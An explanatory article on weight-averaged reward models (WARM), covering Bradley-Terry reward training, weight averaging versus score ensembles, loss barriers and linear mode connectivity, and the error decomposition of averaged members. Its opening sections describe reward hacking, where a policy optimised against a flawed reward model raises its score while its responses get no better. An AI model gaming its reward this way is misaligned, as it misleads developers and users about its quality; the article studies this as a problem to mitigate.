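# Weight-averaged reward models: why they need similar members, and what that costs in diversity

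## What is a weight-averaged reward model, and why average weights instead of scores?

A weight-averaged reward model is a single neural network that scores a language model's responses. Its parameters are the arithmetic mean of the parameters of several separately trained scoring networks. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the method in January 2024 as WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models), to make such scores harder to exploit with little extra computation. The older alternative runs every network on each response and averages the scores. Averaging the parameters takes much less computation because only one network has to run. But it works only when the networks closely resemble one another, and combining near-copies may not help much.

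### How a reward model learns, and what it steers

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus (pretraining), then to imitate good responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). The next stage of training needs a measure of quality, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. So developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design as a language model with a small scoring head on top.

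The training data are preference pairs. A human annotator, or another language model standing in for one, compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Write x⁺ for the prompt with the preferred response, x⁻ for the same prompt with the rejected response, and r(x; w) for the score that a network with parameters, or weights, w gives to x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

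P(x⁺ preferred to x⁻) = σ( r(x⁺; w) − r(x⁻; w) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training searches for the weights that minimise the average negative logarithm of this probability:

L(w) = − mean over all pairs of log σ( r(x⁺; w) − r(x⁻; w) )

The loss is small when the network scores the preferred response well above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected response moves further ahead. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, a reward model has no natural zero, and adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

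There are two main ways to use the finished reward model to steer a language model, called the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy. Reinforcement learning updates the policy's weights over thousands of steps. At each step, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution over responses has moved from another. For best-of-n, this distance has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

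### Why a high score can mean a bad response

A reward model is trained on a limited number of pairs, some of them wrongly labelled, and it overrates certain responses. Optimizing a policy for the highest score also pushes it toward those responses. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy's score rises but its responses get no better by the standard the score is meant to represent. *WARM* mentions needlessly long and linguistically flawed text as typical results. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a second term, reward overoptimization, only for the measurable part, which is a decline under some stronger evaluation.

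Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that decline. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised policies against the small models and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, the best-of-n results followed the curve

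R(d) = d (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They had fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. One reservation applies to this design wherever it appears. The gold standard is itself a reward model, and a response that fools it as well will pass for a good one.

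Gao and colleagues also give a simple account of why optimising a flawed score selects for its errors. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. A response that scores one point above the average is then better, on average, by only Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of a point. If quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent gain is error. This account understates the problem, because under it true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, whereas the measured curves turn down. Some errors must be more harmful than independent, normally distributed noise. They presumably matter most for responses unlike those in the training data, and an optimised policy ends up producing such responses.

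More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with current models, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and best-of-n up to n = 8,192. In their theory, the attainable gain grows as the square root of the KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted that form closely. Over this range the data grow five-hundredfold, while the square root of the logarithm grows only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The theory's upper bound holds for any way of turning the comparisons into a reward model, including combining several reward models trained on the same comparisons. But the theory assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any response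 outside it. Pretrained networks generalise well beyond the pairs they were trained on, so a fixed dataset may allow larger gains than the bound suggests.

### Averaging the scores, averaging the weights

One way to extract more is to train several reward models on the same data and combine them. In the simple account above, the mean of M scores with fully independent errors has an error variance of Var(Z)/M. With four members, the real share of an apparent gain would rise from one half to four fifths. Real members do not have independent errors, so averaging helps less than this, and how much less is the central question here. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes ensembles as a common heuristic against reward hacking and gives a formal reason for using them. If a reward model is close to the true reward on average, the gain from optimising against it carries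 over to the true reward. However, the paper measures closeness on the starting policy's responses, and optimisation moves the policy away from those.

Let w_1, …, w_M be the weights of the M members. A prediction ensemble computes every member's score and takes the mean:

r_ens(x) = (1/M) · [ r(x; w_1) + … + r(x; w_M) ]

A weight average takes the mean of the parameters first, number by number, and computes one score with the result:

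r_avg(x) = r(x; w̄), where w̄ = (1/M) · (w_1 + … + w_M)

If neural networks were linear in their weights, averaging weights would give the same result as averaging scores. They are not, and a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v, shows the difference. If one member has weights (1, 1) and another has (1.2, 0.9), they multiply the input by 1 and by 1.08. The mean of their scores is 1.04 times the input, and the averaged weights, (1.1, 0.95), give nearly the same result, 1.045 times the input. If the second member instead has weights (−1, −1), it computes the same function as the first, and averaging their scores still works. But their averaged weights are (0, 0), so the resulting network returns zero for every input. Weight averaging requires members whose weights are close, or at least connected by a straight path along which performance does not drop,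 and agreement between their outputs does not guarantee this.

Once the reward models are trained, averaging their weights takes less memory and compute than averaging their scores. Both methods need M training runs, but an ensemble must then hold M sets of weights in memory and make M forward passes for each response it scores, while the weight-averaged model needs only one of each. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so ten of them take up 140, while their average takes up 14. Reinforcement learning for 8,000 steps with 128 responses each requires about a million scores. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of up to ten reward models but used only two in its prediction ensembles, for computational reasons. The training runs may also add less compute than they seem to, because a team that tries several learning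 rates trains several reward models anyway and would otherwise discard all but one.

*UMM-RM* (2025) lists some intermediate designs. In one, the ensemble's members share a network body and differ only in their scoring heads. In another, the members are small trainable additions (LoRA adapters) to a common network. Both designs save memory, and the first also saves most of the computation, but they make the members more alike.

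Running every model in an ensemble does not guarantee protection against reward hacking either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four evaluator models from different families as the reward. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but with longer training it kept climbing while the true accuracy fell. This shows that several evaluators can be wrong together, although the result does not transfer directly to Bradley-Terry reward models, because these evaluators were language models judging whether a solution was right, with no Bradley-Terry training.

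### The WARM recipe

Ramé and colleagues set three aims for a reward model. The first is efficiency, which means that scoring should take no more memory or computation than a single network does. The second is reliability under distribution shift. The preference pairs come from other models or earlier versions of the policy, and the policy's responses look less like them as training proceeds. The scores must remain sensible on these out-of-distribution responses. The third is robustness to inconsistent labels. Annotators get tired, disagree with one another and fall back on easy signs of quality such as length, politeness or bullet points. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% between labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In their view, a prediction ensemble helps with the second aim but fails the other two. The claim about labels is the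 more surprising one, and it rests on a separate argument about what averaging removes.

The procedure starts from one pretrained language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and adds a scoring head, which is a single linear layer. A step called linear probing trains only the head while the rest of the network stays frozen, so every member starts fine-tuning with the same head. A randomly initialized head would cause large, arbitrary updates to the network early in fine-tuning, distorting what it learned in pretraining and pushing the members apart. Ramé, in slides also titled *WARM*, reports that averaging the weights consistently matched or beat averaging the scores except when he left out linear probing.

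Ramé and colleagues then fine-tuned M reward models separately on the same preference pairs, each with the Bradley-Terry loss. The runs saw the data in different orders and used slightly different settings, with a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001 and a dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random) of 5% or 10%. They kept these ranges narrow so that the resulting weights would remain suitable for averaging. They also started the runs from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning, taken after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps, a variation they named Baklava. Finally, they averaged the M sets of weights equally. In the main experiments, they trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten.

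The averaged model works as an ordinary reward model, for best-of-n or reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, on summarisation, a policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single member in 79.4% of cases, as judged by a larger language model.

### Earlier uses of weight averaging

Weight averaging was an established technique by 2024, when Ramé and colleagues applied it to reward models, by their account for the first time. Stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines checkpoints from a single training run. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged separately fine-tuned image classifiers under the name "model soups", and Ramé and colleagues present WARM as following that strategy. DiWA (diverse weight averaging), also from 2022 and with Ramé as first author, aimed to improve out-of-distribution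 accuracy and attributed much of the gain to differences among the members. The WARM experiments give limited support to this explanation. Averaging two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run gave lower accuracy than averaging separate runs, because late checkpoints are too similar to add much and early ones are worse.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google has since used an improved version of WARM in the reinforcement learning of its Gemma 3 models, with weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback.

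The method's main difficulty is that its members must be similar enough to average but different enough for averaging to help. Averaging ten identical reward models just produces the same model again. If ten models had only their training data in common, they might correct many of each other's mistakes, but the average of their weights would probably be useless. Ramé and colleagues call this a "delicate trade-off". They keep the members similar by using a shared pretrained network and head, and make them slightly different by varying the data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint.

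## When can the weights of two reward models be averaged at all?

Averaging the weights of two neural networks should normally fail, because each weight's effect depends on the weights around it, and two networks can arrange the same calculation differently. This problem can occur even in networks with only two hidden units.

### One function, two arrangements

Suppose a reward model receives just two numbers about a response, x₁ and x₂, and passes them to two hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies relu, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In network A, the first unit reads x₁, the second reads x₂, and the output weights are (1, −1). The score is

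r_A(x) = relu(x₁) − relu(x₂)

Network B is network A with its hidden units in the opposite order. Its first unit takes x₂ as input, its second takes x₁, and its output weights are (−1, 1). B gives every response the same score as A.

Averaging the two models' weights makes both hidden units compute relu((x₁ + x₂)/2). Each output weight becomes the mean of 1 and −1, which is 0, so every response scores zero.

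The same thing can happen in any layer of any size. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks, gives the general argument. Let a layer compute φ(Wz), where z is its input, W its weight matrix and φ a function such as relu that acts on each unit separately. Let V be the next layer's weight matrix. Reordering the units multiplies W by a permutation matrix P, and multiplying V by the transpose of P undoes the change:

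V Pᵀ φ(P W z) = V Pᵀ P φ(W z) = V φ(W z)

The units in a layer of d units can be ordered in d! ways, and the counts multiply across layers. Ten units allow about 3.6 million orderings, and two layers of ten allow about 13 trillion. Two training runs that start from different random weights have almost no chance of ending with the same ordering.

Researchers call a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged a symmetry, and reordering is only one example. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, describes another. In a relu network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. A unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1 is therefore equivalent to one with 10 and 0.1, but averaging the two gives 5.5 and 0.55, which roughly triples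 the unit's contribution. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and most reward models, have an even richer set of continuous symmetries, according to Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone in *Model Merging*, the slides of a 2025 conference tutorial.

### The loss barrier

To find out whether two networks can be averaged, researchers evaluate the networks on the straight line between them. With a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1, the points on that line are (1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂, and the plain average lies at λ = ½. The loss barrier is the greatest height by which the loss on the line exceeds the interpolated losses of its ends:

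B(w₁, w₂) = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂) − [(1 − λ)L(w₁) + λL(w₂)] }

Crisostomi instead subtracts the plain mean of the two end losses, which gives nearly the same value when those losses are about equal. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a solution that training has reached. A basin here is a region of weight space in which a straight line between any two solutions has no barrier.

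When x₁ and x₂ are both positive, interpolating between networks A and B with mixing coefficient λ gives a score of (1 − 2λ)²(x₁ − x₂). Suppose both networks score the preferred response in a pair two points above the rejected one, for a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.13. At λ = 0.25, the margin is half a point and the loss is 0.47. At the midpoint, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss barrier is 0.57, even though A and B compute the same function.

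In 2018, two groups, led by Garipov and Draxler, showed that a bent or curved path of low loss often joins separately trained networks. Such a path doesn't mean the networks' weights can be averaged, because the average lies on the straight line between them, where the loss can still be high.

Researchers don't yet know how much of the barrier arises only because the two networks order their units differently. Crisostomi discusses a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions would have no barrier between them if their units were first put in matching order, and researchers have built algorithms that search for such an order. If the conjecture holds, independent runs mostly find compatible solutions that differ only in the order of their units. Reward model developers can usually avoid the question by keeping that order the same across models.

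### How much training two networks must share

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how early two training runs can separate and still end up connected. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. Then they evaluated 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the copies' final weights. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line between the two copies minus the copies' mean error, and treated a difference below two percentage points as no barrier. They repeated this for many values of k, averaging each result over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders.

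With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights. LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, was the only network that passed. For the others, the error between the two ends rose to the level of random guessing. But every network passed once the copies had shared an early part of their training.

| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits (MNIST) | none |
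| VGG-16 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | large photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | large photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether later splits helped only by leaving the copies less time to drift apart. They gave copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers hardly changed, so the result depended on the state of the network at the split. Whether two networks connect also depends partly on the data used to check. The percentages apply to test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed more shared training before the split, and Inception-v3 copies did not connect at any split tested.

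Fine-tuning one pretrained model twice resembles a very late split, with all of pretraining shared. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning also changes the data and the task and usually adds a new output layer. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this case directly in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained classifier twice on each of several new tasks, which included classifying chest X-rays (from CheXpert) and photographs, clip art and quick sketches (from DomainNet). For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same tasks from random weights.

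Pairs of fine-tunes generally showed no barrier, and some mixtures did slightly better than either end. Pairs trained from scratch showed clear barriers, even when both runs began from the same random weights. On the X-rays, even a single from-scratch run had a small barrier between its best and last checkpoints, while the fine-tuned run had none. Neyshabur and colleagues also extended the line between two fine-tunes past both ends to find the edges of the basin. For the DomainNet photographs, test error inside the basin averaged 21.1%, and a typical point differed from that by less than half a percentage point.

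These experiments used image classifiers. For language, Raffel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gueta and colleagues, in which language models fine-tuned on the same dataset ended up in one region of weight space and could be interpolated. None of these studies involved a network trained on preferences.

### The test for reward models

Ramé and colleagues stated the condition for reward models in terms of pairwise accuracy, Acc, which is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores at least as high as the rejected one. Two fine-tunes w₁ and w₂ of one pretrained network pass if, for every λ from 0 to 1,

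Acc((1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(w₁) + λ·Acc(w₂)

At λ = ½, this means the averaged model ranks pairs at least as well as its two members do on average, but not necessarily as well as the better one.

This requirement differs from the absence of a loss barrier because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the difference. On positive inputs, every mixture of networks A and B ranks all pairs exactly as A does, except at the midpoint, where all scores are equal. Three tenths of the way from A to B, the score differences have shrunk to 16% of their original size, but accuracy is unchanged. The formula counts ties as correct, so it gives the constant network at the midpoint an accuracy of 100%. This is only a flaw in the definition, because real reward models rarely produce exact ties. Shrinking the scores doesn't affect best-of-n sampling,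 which uses only their order, but it could matter in reinforcement learning, which weighs the score against a KL penalty. Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so two reward models can pass the accuracy test and still have an average that steers a policy more weakly than either would alone.

The evidence for the inequality comes from four pairs of reward models. All were small PaLM-XXS models, trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts with preference labels from a larger model. The first pair was two checkpoints from the same run, after 8,000 and 10,000 steps. The second pair differed only in data order, the third had learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00004, and the fourth started from different supervised fine-tuning checkpoints. Ramé and colleagues tested the mixtures on 92,000 pairs of summaries from other models, and the mixtures scored above the interpolated accuracies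 of the two models in each pair. All accuracies fell between about 75.8% and 76.5%. With 92,000 pairs, the sampling error of a single accuracy is roughly 0.14 points, so the gains are small but probably real, and a collapse like that of A and B would have been obvious.

That is good evidence that such pairs can be averaged, but it covers only pairs, from one model family, at one size and on one task. The average of three models lies inside the triangle they form, and low loss along the sides does not guarantee low loss in the middle. Ramé and colleagues averaged up to ten reward models without a collapse, which is better evidence on this point than more pairwise tests would be.

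The inequality also failed in one of their own experiments, in which they swapped a quarter of the training labels. The mixtures fell below the interpolated accuracy on the pairs with swapped labels but stayed above it on correctly labelled training pairs and on test pairs. A claim of connectivity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the dataset used to measure it, although agreeing less with wrong labels is hardly a defect in a reward model.

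### What keeps fine-tunes connected

The shared pretrained base matters most. Crisostomi attributes the connection partly to pretraining, which has already fixed the configuration of the units. If a unit in the third layer responds to negation, for example, it does so in every member when fine-tuning starts. Small updates may adjust that response, but they are unlikely to make the unit swap roles with another, so averaging combines several versions of the same unit. This explanation is not a proof, and it doesn't rule out a fine-tuning run that changes the weights enough to break the correspondence between units.

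A second result in the thesis makes "far enough" more precise. If fine-tuning consisted of one step of gradient descent on a full dataset, each member would equal the base minus the learning rate times a gradient. The average of the members would be the base minus the learning rate times the mean gradient, which is a single step on their combined loss, so we would expect averaging to work. Crisostomi shows that with several passes over the data, the weights differ from this one-step result by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with the square of the learning rate, so a tenfold higher learning rate allows a hundredfold larger difference. This result describes plain gradient descent on full datasets, whereas the WARM reward models were trained for 10,000 steps on small batches with a more elaborate optimizer. It therefore supports moderate learning rates but doesn't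 establish which ones are safe. Ramé and colleagues chose their narrow range on the advice of earlier work on weight averaging.

The scoring head needs separate treatment because pretraining does not supply one. The score is h · f(x), where f(x) is the list of features the network's body computes for a response and h is the list of weights in the head. To raise the score of a preferred response, training moves its features in the direction of h. If two members started with different random heads, those directions would be almost perpendicular, as random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always are, so each member would learn to express quality along a different direction.

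A rough calculation shows how much averaging loses when the members' heads differ. Suppose that fine-tuning adds g to each member's score for a good response by shifting the features along that member's head, and that averaging the bodies averages the shifts. If two members have perpendicular heads h₁ and h₂, averaging the bodies halves each shift, and averaging the heads halves its effect on the score again. Each shift then contributes g/4, so the averaged model gains g/2, half of what either member gained. With M members whose heads are mutually perpendicular, it gains g/M. If all members share one head h, the averaged model keeps all of g.

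WARM avoids this problem because its members all start with the same linear-probed head, even when they start from different supervised fine-tuning checkpoints. The benefit of linear probing in Ramé's slides could come from sharing the head or from the smaller early updates that a fitted head allows.

### Shared base, short distance, straight connection

The fine-tunes that Neyshabur and colleagues studied came from the same base, lay close together in weight space and had no barrier between them. These properties often occur together, but having one does not guarantee the others.

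A shared base does not guarantee a connection. A high enough learning rate can carry a run out of the region where pretraining left it, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge work that found limits to the connection between fine-tunes. A pretrained base is not always necessary either, since the two copies of LeNet shared only their random starting weights. A shared base also does not determine how far apart the models end up. On the DomainNet photographs, fine-tunes were about 165 units from the pretrained network but 193 units from each other, measured as straight-line distance between the weights.

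The distance between two networks is also a poor guide to whether they are connected. On DomainNet, fine-tuned networks were 178 to 219 units apart and networks trained from scratch were 777 to 822 units apart, so closeness could have explained why the fine-tuned ones were connected. The gap was much smaller on the chest X-rays, where two fine-tuned networks 200 units apart had no barrier between them, but two networks trained from scratch 255 units apart did.

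Networks A and B show that no fixed distance between two models is small enough to guarantee that averaging will work. They are about 3.5 units apart. Dividing all their weights by 100 brings them within 0.035 units of each other and leaves every ranking unchanged, yet their average still gives every response a score of zero. Two reward models can also be very far apart and have no loss barrier between them. If they share a frozen body and differ only in their heads, the score is linear in the head weights, so the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in those weights. This means that as the weights move in a straight line from one head to the other, the loss never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends, however far apart the heads are.

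Closeness does guarantee something else, which is that the weight average will behave like the prediction ensemble. Let d be the difference between two members' weights and H the matrix of second derivatives of the score at their midpoint. Expanding the score around the midpoint gives

r_ens(x) − r_avg(x) ≈ (1/8) dᵀ H d

The terms proportional to d cancel, so halving the distance cuts the discrepancy to about a quarter. The formula is exact for the earlier toy network with weights u and v, where the discrepancy is −0.005 times the input for members (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.9), and the entire score for members (1, 1) and (−1, −1). How close the members must be therefore depends on how sharply the score curves between them.

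Connectivity is a weaker condition, because the averaged model can give quite different scores from the ensemble as long as it performs no worse than its members on the chosen test. It is also easy to check, since averaging the weights takes almost no computation and one pass over a set of held-out pairs gives the accuracy. But connectivity measured on held-out pairs may not extend to the out-of-distribution responses that an optimized policy produces.

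## Why does similarity between members limit what averaging can gain?

Averaging two reward models that pass the connectivity test can still bring no improvement, because the average keeps any mistake that both models make. In the 1990s, researchers derived exactly how much a prediction ensemble improves on its members. Their result also holds for averaged weights, with one correction.

### The error of an averaged score

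Suppose a response has a true score y. A reward model gives it a score f, which depends partly on chance factors in training, such as the order of the data. Let f̄ be the mean of f over all these chance factors. The bias is y − f̄, and the variance is the mean of (f − f̄)². A single model's expected squared error is bias² + variance.

Now average the scores of M members that all come from the same training procedure. The mean of the average is still f̄, so the bias stays the same. The variance of a sum adds up M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of members, and averaging divides the total by M²:

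expected squared error = bias² + var/M + ((M − 1)/M) · cov

The covariance, cov, is the mean product of two members' deviations from f̄. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits this decomposition to Ueda and Nakano (1996). *DICE* (Ramé and Cord, 2021), a paper on training more varied ensembles, points out that the variance falls by the full factor of M only if the members' errors are uncorrelated.

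If each member has variance 1, the covariance equals the correlation ρ, and the variance of the average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/M.

| Members | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| unlimited | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |

Averaging two members with a correlation of 0.3 works better than averaging any number of members with a correlation of 0.8. At 0.8, even infinitely many members are equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones, and most of the small gain comes from the first few.

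An older result, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994, gives the gain on a single response, without any averaging over chance:

ensemble's squared error = members' mean squared error − mean squared distance of the members' scores from the ensemble's score

Suppose the true score is 2 and two members give 3 and 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The ensemble averages their scores to 4, which has a squared error of 4, so the gain is 1. If the members give 3 and 1 instead, their mean squared error is 1 and the ensemble's is 0, so the gain is again 1. The gain matches because the members disagree by the same amount in both cases, and we can calculate it without knowing the true score. But the remaining error is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, and we can't tell which case applies from the disagreement alone.

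More disagreement isn't always better, because a member that gives wild scores increases the members' mean error as well as their disagreement. Wood and colleagues therefore argue for balancing diversity against bias and variance instead of maximising it.

### The correction for averaged weights

In the paper that introduced DiWA, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended the decomposition to a network with averaged weights:

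expected squared error = bias² + var/M + ((M − 1)/M) · cov + O(Δ²)

Here Δ² is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and the member farthest from them. The last term, called the locality term, shrinks at least as fast as Δ² as the members move closer together. The notation does not specify the term's size or sign.

The term comes from extending the earlier Taylor expansion for two members to M members. Write each member's weights as w̄ + d_i, where d_i is the member's offset from the average w̄, and let g and H be the score's gradient and second-derivative matrix at w̄. Then

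r(x; w̄ + d_i) ≈ r(x; w̄) + gᵀd_i + ½ d_iᵀ H d_i

The offsets sum to zero, so the gradient terms again cancel in the mean, which leaves

r_avg(x) − r_ens(x) ≈ −½ · mean of d_iᵀ H d_i

With two members, each offset is half the difference between them, which gives the factor of 1/8 in the earlier formula.

The difference between the weight average and the prediction ensemble can move the score toward the truth as well as away from it, so the locality term does not always increase the error. In one DiWA experiment, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers from a shared pretrained network on clip art, product pictures and photographs, then tested them on artworks. The weight average of 20 classifiers was right on 67.3% of the artworks and the prediction ensemble on 66.1%. In the WARM experiments, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy on out-of-distribution summaries at every mixing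 coefficient between two reward models.

In the DiWA paper, Ramé and colleagues call the covariance and locality terms "antagonistic". Lowering the covariance requires members with different outputs, and therefore different weights. But as the weights move further apart, the averaged network's outputs can diverge from the ensemble's, and the ensemble's error formula then no longer describes the averaged network. In the same image experiment, starting each member with its own random output layer instead of a shared one raised the ensemble's accuracy from 66.1% to 67.5% but lowered the weight average's from 67.3% to 65.0%.

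How strict is this conflict? Inserting the Taylor expansion into the squared error gives the weight average's gain over its members on one response:

gain ≈ mean of (gᵀd_i)² + (r_avg − y) · mean of d_iᵀ H d_i

The first part of the gain is the members' disagreement, which is never negative. The second comes from the curvature of the score and can have either sign. Doubling every member's offset from the average weights quadruples both parts, so keeping the members close makes the weight average more faithful to the ensemble but reduces the gain at the same rate. Ideally, the members would differ in directions where the score changes steeply but almost linearly. In the extreme case, they differ only in their heads, so the curvature is zero and the weight average matches the ensemble at any distance. The conflict between faithfulness and gain is therefore a strong tendency in deep networks,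 not a mathematical necessity. In practice, Ramé and colleagues require only that the members be linearly connected, which is a weaker condition than closeness.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, compare the losses of the two methods directly. They mixed the weights of two models that generate traffic situations for testing self-driving software. With half the squared error as the loss L, and with both models weighted equally, their result is

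L_avg − L_ens ≈ (1/8) · (D² − L″)

D is the difference between the two members' outputs. L″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the mixing coefficient, measured on the straight line between the members. An upward-curving loss is not enough to make weight averaging better than the ensemble, because L″ and D² overlap. If the output changes linearly along the line, the two methods give the same output. L″ then equals D², and the apparent advantage that curvature gives the weight average cancels the one that disagreement gives the ensemble. In their experiments, Nie and colleagues did get a better balance of realism and aggressive driving from mixing weights than from mixing outputs.

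Wortsman and colleagues had already derived the version for classification losses in *Model soups* (2022), where the term that favours the ensemble also shrinks when the averaged model is confident. For a preference pair, this term becomes p(1 − p)D², where p is the probability the averaged model gives the preferred response, and D is now the difference between the two members' margins (the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the averaged model is undecided and about 0.10 when its margin is two points. In tests on fine-tuned image classifiers, the approximation correlated strongly with the true difference in loss once the runs with the highest learning rate were excluded. Those runs had ended far from the pretrained network, where Wortsman and colleagues did not expect a local approximation to be accurate.

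### Splitting the error by its source

For a reward model, some of the shared error comes from the pretrained base and some from the preference data. Keep the preference data fixed and imagine drawing a pretrained base at random, then fine-tuning it in a randomly chosen run. The error on a given response then has three parts:

error = c + b + e

The common error, c, is the mean error over all bases and runs. The base-shared error, b, is how far the mean error for one base differs from c. The run-specific error, e, is how far a single run's error differs from the mean error for its base.

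If annotators liked long summaries, every reward model trained on their choices would overrate length, which is common error. One pretrained base might represent a confident tone and factual correctness in much the same way, so that all its fine-tunes overrate confident answers, which is base-shared error. A single run might overrate summaries that end in a question because a few mislabelled ones appeared late in its training.

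Let B be the variance of b from base to base, and W the variance of e from run to run, averaged over bases. By the law of total variance, a single model's variance is B + W. Fine-tuning one base M times averages out only the run-specific part, whereas using M independent bases averages out both:

M fine-tunes of one base: c² + B + W/M

M bases, fine-tuned once each: c² + (B + W)/M

With B = W = 0.5 and M = 5, averaging five fine-tunes of one base leaves a variance of 0.6, while averaging five fine-tunes of different bases leaves 0.2. Adding more fine-tunes of one base can't reduce the variance below 0.5, which is the variance left by averaging just two fine-tunes of different bases. Neither method changes c².

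These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured B and W in this form for the WARM reward models. The formula for separate bases also assumes that the bases are independent draws from some population. Real language models are trained on overlapping text, so they may share many errors. In this split, any error common to all bases is part of c.

The two formulas predict that ensembles of networks fine-tuned from one base should do worse than ensembles built from several bases. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) reports that, for classifiers, ensembles of up to five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint did significantly worse than ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. This held for both types of pretraining and on all the tasks tested. The networks from one checkpoint also had no significant barriers between them, so the networks that could be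 averaged gained less from ensembling.

Whether the error shared through a base counts as covariance or as bias depends on whether the base is allowed to vary. If the base is drawn at random, two fine-tunes of it share the same b, so their errors have covariance B, and a correlation of 0.5 when B = W. Once a team has chosen its base, b is the same in every run and becomes part of the bias. Independent runs then have zero covariance, and the expected squared error is (c + b)² + W/M, which gives the same total as before when averaged over all possible bases. So a report that independent runs on one base have uncorrelated errors may mean only that its author counted the shared errors as bias. A team can estimate W from repeated runs on one base, but it can't learn anything about c or b from how closely those runs agree, however many it trains.

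This also explains how varying the hyperparameters can help when the base is fixed. Doing so increases the variance between runs, which by itself makes each member worse. It helps if the members stay about as accurate as before, because more of each member's error is then specific to its run, and averaging can remove that part.

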